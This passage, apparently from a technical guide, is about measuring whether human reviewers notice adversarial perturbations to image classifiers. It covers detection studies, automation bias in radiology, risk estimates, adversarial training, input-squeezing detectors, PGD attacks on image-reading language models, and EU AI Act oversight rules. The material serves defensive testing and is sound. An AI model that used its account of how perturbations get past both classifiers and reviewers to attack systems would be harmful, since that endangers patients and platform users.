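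Neither the readers' experience nor the time they spent on each image explains the differences in their results. Before the training, Reader 4 spent about 7 seconds on each image and Reader 5 spent about 19. With only five readers, an average would hide how much their results differed, so a tester should report each person's results.

Two of the readers also judged smaller versions of the images. Reader 2 detected 31% of the alterations in these, compared with 51% at full study size, but her false alarm rate was 8%. Her d′ was therefore 0.91, more than twice as high as before. Her detection rate alone would have suggested that the smaller images were harder for her.

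These rates don't apply to perturbations of a few levels. The generator changed the anatomy, so a radiologist who missed the tampering might also have made a different diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch faint noise more easily, because the machine's diagnosis would be plainly wrong. But that only helps if the expert also makes a diagnosis, which the readers in their study didn't have to do.

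The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so testers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing the rates. An "unsure" option also makes the rates ambiguous, but a scale of certainty avoids this. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, three clinicians rated 180 mammograms, half of them synthetic, on a six-step scale from real to fake. A tester can use such ratings from one session to compute both rates at strict, lenient and intermediate thresholds.

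### Designing the test

The best participants are the people who will do the reviewing, or others with the same training. Online volunteers cost less and are easier to recruit in large numbers, but some don't pay attention. In their online experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues mixed 8 trials with obvious answers into 104 and ended the session of anyone who failed one of them (or two, in one experiment).

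A tester should show the original next to the altered image only if reviewers will also have the original in their work. Looking for differences between two images is much easier than judging one image alone. It also helps to show each person only one version of a picture, as Sharif and colleagues did with unaltered and altered images.

Viewing time should also match the job. Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for only 63 milliseconds to study the earliest stages of vision. Zhou and colleagues let radiologists take as long as they thought clinically reasonable, which is a better model for testing reviewers.

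Testers usually take too little care over how the images are displayed. Survey websites may compress or resize the images, which can remove a perturbation of one or two levels before anyone sees it. The tester should therefore check the file that the participant's browser receives, and record the screen, the viewing distance and the zoom. Zooming in makes fine speckle coarser and often easier to see, so reviewers who can zoom at work should also be able to zoom in the test. Sharif and colleagues showed their tiny images at the original size and at two and four times that size.

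Asking reviewers whether someone has altered an image warns them that it may have been altered. To find out what reviewers notice without a warning, a tester can mix some altered images into one group's ordinary work and give the group a way to report anything odd. A second group can do the same work after a warning. The difference between the groups' results measures the effect of the warning.

The share of unaltered images in a test affects the false alarm rate, sometimes greatly. Before showing the radiologists the mixed set, Zhou and colleagues gave them 100 mammograms without telling them that all were real. Reader 4 called 40% of them fake. In the mixed set, she called only 6% of the real images fake, and the other four readers also accepted more real images than before. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing altered images taught the readers what to look for. A half-and-half test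 may therefore understate the false alarm rate of reviewers who almost never see an altered image.

I would also include images with harmless changes, such as camera noise or compression about as strong as the perturbation. If people call these altered as often as the attacked images, they are noticing poor image quality, and reviewers who work with poor images every day will learn to ignore it.

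The number of images limits how precise the result can be. If a person detects half of 200 altered images, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 10 images, it is about 31 points. A short survey therefore needs many participants, and even then it gives only a rough estimate of each person's detection rate.

### The survey of bird photographs

Redgrave and Czajka ran the study that comes closest to what a tester of small perturbations needs. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images, made from ten photographs of birds in five versions each: the original, and versions with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. The photographs came from a pool of 1,000, five for each of 200 species. An attack on one of two ordinary types of network had produced the altered versions. Participants said whether each image had been perturbed.

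People almost always missed perturbations of 1 level, but they detected those of 4 levels more than half the time and those of 8 levels more than 80% of the time. An attacker has little need for the more visible ones, since 1 level was enough to fool the ordinary networks.

The survey also recorded how often people called the originals perturbed (the false alarm rate), but Redgrave and Czajka discuss only the detection rates. The false alarm rate was probably low, because people almost always missed a perturbation of 1 level, and the originals can't have looked very different from those images. If the false alarm rate was 10%, detecting 80% at 8 levels means a d′ of 2.1, and detecting 50% at 4 levels means 1.3. If it was 20%, the values are 1.7 and 0.8. On either assumption, people could see the larger perturbations and weren't just guessing.

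Altered images were probably easier to detect in the survey than they would be at work, because participants knew that some images were altered and saw examples before starting. They saw an original photograph beside one with an 8-level perturbation, and then another original beside one with a 1-level perturbation, to show how hard the task could be. From the 8-level example, people could learn to recognize adversarial speckle, which an untrained reviewer might blame on a bad camera. After seeing the 1-level example, people may have become suspicious of clean images or decided that small perturbations weren't worth looking for. Every participant saw the examples, so we can't tell how much they mattered. The mammogram study suggests that examples can change a person's threshold, sensitivity or both, and not always for the better.

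Each participant also saw every bird five times, so they could compare the versions from memory. Four-fifths of the images were altered, a far higher share than any reviewer is likely to see. But the participants were untrained and had no professional reason to look closely, and a specialist who handles such photographs every day might do better.

The perturbations came from fixed-budget attacks, which tend to change many pixel values by close to the full allowance. An attack that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation spreads its changes differently, so its images might be easier or harder to spot at the same L∞ size. I therefore take 4 levels as a rough guide to where untrained people start to notice this kind of speckle in similar photographs. A tester with other images, such as X-rays with large smooth areas, needs to run a new survey.

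### When the perturbation sways the reviewer

A perturbation that people don't consciously notice might still push their judgement towards the classifier's wrong label. An independent label from a human reviewer would then be a less reliable check on the classifier.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", after seeing a picture for 63 milliseconds. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32 levels, large enough to notice on the screen. To make them more likely to affect people, the researchers computed them against ten networks at once and put a layer that imitates the eye's blur in front of each network. For comparison, they added the same perturbations upside down to other images. Flipping a perturbation keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks.

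Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that people made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

A perturbation this large can cover up the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, which may explain part of the effect. When another 50 people had unlimited time for the cats and dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of the images with the perturbation the right way up, compared with 8.9% with it upside down.

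The newer experiments used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit, with nearly 400 people in each. In one, participants saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The attack had pushed one copy towards the label in the question and the other towards a different label. At 2 levels, people chose the copy pushed towards the label in the question on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A neural network that the attack had not used chose it on 85.3%. Across the three main experiments, Cohen's d at 2 levels was only about 0.2, and the effect grew with the size of the perturbation.

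An effect of 2 percentage points is real but tiny. Distinguishing 52% from chance at the usual confidence level takes about 2,400 answers. The task was also designed to detect even a very small influence, because the two copies were otherwise identical and neither answer contradicted what the picture showed. When people had to identify a single image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. This effect is unlikely to mislead a reviewer who labels each image, except perhaps when the image is already ambiguous.

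These results seem to conflict with *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which Zhou and Firestone (2018) doubted that people could see the wrong label in images with the subtlest perturbations, even if forced to choose. One such perturbation made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. They pointed out that eyesight is limited and that some perturbations are too faint for a monitor to show. In their experiments, they asked 1,800 people to guess the label a machine had given to various adversarial images. With two labels to choose from, people picked the machine's label for one set of synthetic patterns 74% of the time. But nearly all the images in these experiments had patterns that anyone could see.

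Even when the patterns are visible, people have only a limited ability to guess the machine's label. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. With 48 labels, people agreed with the machine on about 10% of images on average, where chance is 2%. On digits altered with the attack by Papernot and colleagues, they agreed on 16%, where chance is 11%. In a new experiment, all four labels shared some obvious feature with the image, such as a glowing orange curve. Agreement fell almost to chance, at 28.5% compared with 25%.

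Both findings can be true. A 2-level perturbation can shift the results of thousands of forced choices by 2 percentage points even if no one person can work out how the network classified the image. The perturbations were also made differently. The panda's came from one step against one network, while those of Veerabadran and colleagues came from an iterative attack on six networks at once and had to keep working when the image was rotated, shifted or resized.

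Attacking many networks seems to make perturbations more meaningful to people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations of the same image over 270 networks and displayed the result by itself, with the contrast increased. Participants choosing from 20 labels identified what the original image had shown in 80.7% of cases. A perturbation computed against a single network looked like noise. An attacker without access to the classifier may attack many substitute networks at once, so a tester who expects that kind of attack should show reviewers images perturbed that way as well as the white-box ones.

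## Estimating how much human review protects

A tester can estimate how often an attack would get past both the classifier and the reviewer by using the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each input and the rate at which reviewers detect perturbations of each size. The estimate is the average, over all inputs, of the chance that a reviewer misses a perturbation of that input's smallest size.

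### A worked estimate

Suppose five inputs need perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 levels, and reviewers detect perturbations of those sizes 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. These rates are illustrative but roughly match what Redgrave and Czajka found for bird photographs. The last three columns give the chance that an input is mislabeled and nobody notices the alteration. In the fixed-budget columns, the attack applies its whole budget to every input, as FGSM does.

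| Levels needed | Detection rate at that size | Smallest perturbation | Budget of 3 | Budget of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | | 58% | 36% | 20% |

With a budget of 3 levels, the attack fails on the last two inputs and makes its changes to the first two easier to spot than necessary. With a budget of 8 levels, it changes every label, but reviewers catch four out of five alterations.

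No other single budget comes closer to the true risk here than 3 levels. A budget of 1 level gives 18%, and 2 or 5 levels give 32%. If larger perturbations are at least as easy to detect as smaller ones, a fixed-budget test can only match the true risk or understate it. When the budget is below what an input needs, the label doesn't change and the input adds nothing to the total. When the budget is above that, the reviewer is at least as likely to notice, so the input adds no more than it would at the smallest perturbation that changes its label.

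An attack that treats the budget as a cap and looks for the smallest perturbation within it gives a closer estimate. With a cap of 3 levels, the estimate is 46%, which is 12 points too low because it misses the two inputs that need more than 3 levels. A tester who ignores the reviewer would instead overestimate the attacker's success, reporting that an attacker with 8 levels succeeds every time.

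### What the estimate assumes

The 58% is the risk for an attacked input, not the whole system's error rate. It also depends on the attack finding the smallest perturbations. If the attack returned 5 levels for the third input instead of 3, the estimate would fall to 54%, and the system would look safer only because the attack was worse.

The sum uses one detection rate per perturbation size, but reviewers notice speckle less often on a busy background than on a smooth one. Suppose the 40% detection rate at 3 levels is the average of 70% for smooth images and 10% for busy ones. An attacker who can choose the image will pick a busy one and get past review 90% of the time instead of 60%. Testers should therefore measure detection separately for each kind of image they attacked.

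Detection rates from a survey may also be higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary work. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and reviewers have a false alarm rate of 10%, they will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack. Few organisations would investigate them all. Reviewers would probably learn to call fewer images altered, which would also lower their detection rate.

Two further assumptions make a large difference:

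- Reviewers look at every input. If they look at a random quarter, they catch only a quarter as many attacks, and the estimate rises from 58% to about 90%.
- The attacker gets one attempt. Someone who can try three different images without consequences, each with a 58% chance, has a 93% chance that at least one gets through.

The calculation changes if people review only the inputs the classifier is unsure about, as with the phishing-page detector. The smallest perturbation leaves an image just across the decision boundary, so the system would send it to a reviewer. The tester should instead look for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier confident enough in the wrong label for the image to skip review. The detection rate for inputs that skip review is zero, however visible the perturbation.

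### When the reviewer checks the label

So far the reviewer has only looked for tampering. A reviewer could instead label every input independently and overrule the machine. If that reviewer labels 90% of altered images correctly, at most 10% of the errors remain, whether the perturbation is 1 level or 8. A reviewer who sees only the machine's label will miss all five errors in the example, except where the label itself looks implausible.

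Many reviewers fall in between. They see the input and the machine's label together, and the label may influence them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

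| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' ratings were also wrong about 80%, 75% and 55% of the time. They accepted the wrong suggestion at most that often, because some may have chosen a different wrong rating. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of correct ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*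 (2023).

With those cautions, the figures show how much protection the machine's label could take away. Suppose a reviewer detects tampering at the rates in the example and also rates the image. If the two checks were independent, 58% × 55% ≈ 32% of attacks would get past a very experienced reader, and about 47% would get past an inexperienced one. The real figures would probably be higher, because someone who trusts the machine is likely to look less closely at the image.

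In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

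An attacker may prefer the opposite error, a missed finding. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was also small, and its cases were deliberately rich in errors, but the drop suggests that a missing alert can mislead people as much as a false one.

People don't always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study may have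 been more trusting because they were first shown ten correct suggestions in a row.

None of these errors came from adversarial perturbations, and the rates above apply only to attacks aimed at a plausible wrong answer. A hospital can estimate its own rate by giving reviewers unaltered images with wrong but plausible labels and counting how often they accept the labels.

### Whether attackers need small perturbations

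The estimate is useful only if attackers have a reason to keep perturbations small. Gilmer and colleagues argue that they seldom do. They describe five kinds of limit on what an attacker can submit:

- an input that nobody can tell from a given original;
- a given original, changed in any way that preserves its content;
- anything that looks like a normal input;
- anything that carries a particular content, such as an advertisement;
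- anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues found realistic attacks under the last four limits but none that required the first. Yet well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker starts with a given input and may change it only slightly. Some of them describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

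They also showed that resistance to small perturbations doesn't carry over to large ones. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened was the best available defence at the time. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attack could change only the background around each digit, but without limit, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also usually made the network misclassify it, after a median of six tries.

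In some of the proposed attacks, people check the result, which makes a subtle perturbation less useful. A bank teller who compares a cheque with the amount the machine read will reverse the transaction, no matter how faint the alteration is. The attacker would have to fool the teller as well, and an ordinary forgery might do that better.

The best reply is that some settings have an attentive reviewer who opposes the attacker but doesn't independently relabel every input. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can go undiscovered for longer. This case is much narrower than the one the defence papers assumed, and it applies to some systems far more than others.

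Medical images are the clearest example. Zhou and colleagues consider attacks in which hackers or malware gain access to a hospital's images and cause false diagnoses that harm patients, hospitals and insurers. A specialist usually looks at the image and may question obvious speckle, but may also give too much weight to the machine's answer. The tester therefore needs to know the smallest perturbations, the detection rates and how often specialists accept a wrong label. A specialist who reads the scan before seeing the machine's answer should catch most of these attacks.

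In content moderation, the uploader wants people to recognise the content. Viewers may want the upload to succeed, as with pirated sport, or they may be bystanders, as when someone posts intimate pictures to harass another person. Visible changes do little to hinder the attacker in either case, so a test limited to changes of a few levels would miss most of the danger. The test should use large alterations that keep the content recognisable. It might also limit the number of attempts, since a site can ban an uploader after catching one.

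If no person sees the input, as when someone tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, the visibility of a perturbation gives no protection. Biggio and Roli's high-confidence attacks at increasing perturbation budgets are then a better test than the smallest perturbation. So are attacks that don't start from a given image.

### Making the necessary perturbation visible

A defender with human reviewers can train the classifier so that small perturbations no longer change the label. An attacker then needs a larger perturbation, which people are more likely to notice. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the defender can use the combined estimate to judge whether the added protection is worth the lost accuracy.

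The table applies it to four versions of the DenseNet-121 bird classifier from Redgrave and Czajka. It uses the detection rates from the example, with 50% at 4 levels, and counts each image as needing the largest size in its bracket, so an image that flips between 2 and 4 levels counts as needing 4. Images that have not flipped by 8 levels count as safe. All figures are percentages of the test images.

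| Training | Errors without any attack | Added errors that nobody notices, if every image is attacked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 69.2 | 92.3 |
| PGD | 62.6 | 17.2 | 79.8 |
| SIP-AT | 36.7 | 35.6 | 72.3 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 39.3 | 27.2 | 66.5 |

Reviewers hardly protect the ordinary network, because a change of a single level alters nearly every label. PGD training cuts the unnoticed attacks by three quarters, but the network then gets most unaltered photographs wrong. Friendly adversarial training uses images altered just enough to cause a mistake, instead of the worst images the budget allows. In these tests it was more accurate than PGD training at every budget and on unaltered images.

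The total matters only if every image is an attack. Friendly adversarial training makes fewer errors than the ordinary network only when attackers alter more than about 39% of the images. If one unnoticed attack does as much harm as ten ordinary errors, that threshold falls to about 4%. Gilmer and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for another hardened model and find that it would be worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

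They also warn that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs helps a different attacker, who submits such inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This would usually work on the first attempt against the PGD-trained bird network, and there would be no perturbation for a reviewer to see.

The bird data is a hard case, with 200 similar species and few training images. On CIFAR-10, SIP-AT lowered the WideResNet's ordinary accuracy only from 93.6% to 86.1%, which many buyers would accept for the robustness it gained. We can't tell from the bird survey whether people can see a perturbation of a few levels on CIFAR-10's small pictures.

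### Automatic checks and better review

Software can check inputs for tampering before a person does. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on the original input and on simplified copies, which have fewer colour levels or are smoothed. If the outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the program flags the input. Across eleven attacks, this method detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarm rates of around 5%.

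If the check caught 85% of attacks independently of the reviewer, the 58% in the example would fall to about 9%. That estimate is too optimistic against a capable attacker, because the eleven attacks didn't account for the check. An attacker who knows about it can look for a perturbation that also survives the simplification. Xu and colleagues say this makes the attacker's task considerably harder, but they don't guarantee that the attack will fail. Other detectors have failed under such attacks, including the one in the retests by Pintor and colleagues. A tester should attack the classifier and the check together, then use the perturbation sizes from that attack in the estimate. If the attacker needs a larger perturbation to get past both, the check has helped the reviewer even though it no longer catches the attack.

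Automatic checks can also flag failed attempts. Xu and colleagues note that an online service could use those attempts to identify and block an attacker who is still searching. This handles repeated attempts better than a reviewer who judges each image separately.

An image-reading language model could independently label the input as another check. But it has its own gradients, and Fox and colleagues have already run PGD attacks against two such models, so the tester has to include it in the attack. It may also give wrong explanations that persuade people. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

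The simplest improvement may be to have reviewers record their own label before they see the machine's. The machine's label then can't influence theirs, and the software can flag every disagreement. This takes more time because someone has to read every input in full. Adding a second reviewer helps less when both only look for tampering. With the rates in the example and two people who judge independently, the estimate falls from 58% to 40%, but a perturbation of 1 level still gets through 81% of the time.

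RSNA reports that Dratsch also suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it works, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence could backfire under attack, because an attacker who can change the label can often make the classifier very confident in it, and seeing 99% would reassure the reviewer. Explanations have a similar weakness. Sánchez notes that common explanation methods can give different results after small changes to the input, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

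These changes are still needed when reviewers are trained. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language-model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unmodified advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the doctors.

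### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and resistance to attack for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text says providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

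For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Because the two people check the identity itself, the rule can protect against perturbations that neither could see.

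The European Commission's *Article 15* text, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks such as adversarial examples, where appropriate. Providers must also state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The text sets no perturbation budget, attack method or pass mark, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A provider could therefore report accuracy at one large budget without telling the buyer that a perturbation of a single level is enough to change most labels.

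None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products, so the later date applies to many diagnostic classifiers.

The rules apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic classifier in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the rules applying to it. If the clinic wants to know how the classifier and its radiologists would cope with an attack, it will have to ask for the test in the contract.

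The duty on automation bias may achieve little even once it applies. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. The hospital largely decides whether a radiologist reads a scan before or after seeing the machine's answer, and how many scans she has to read in an hour.
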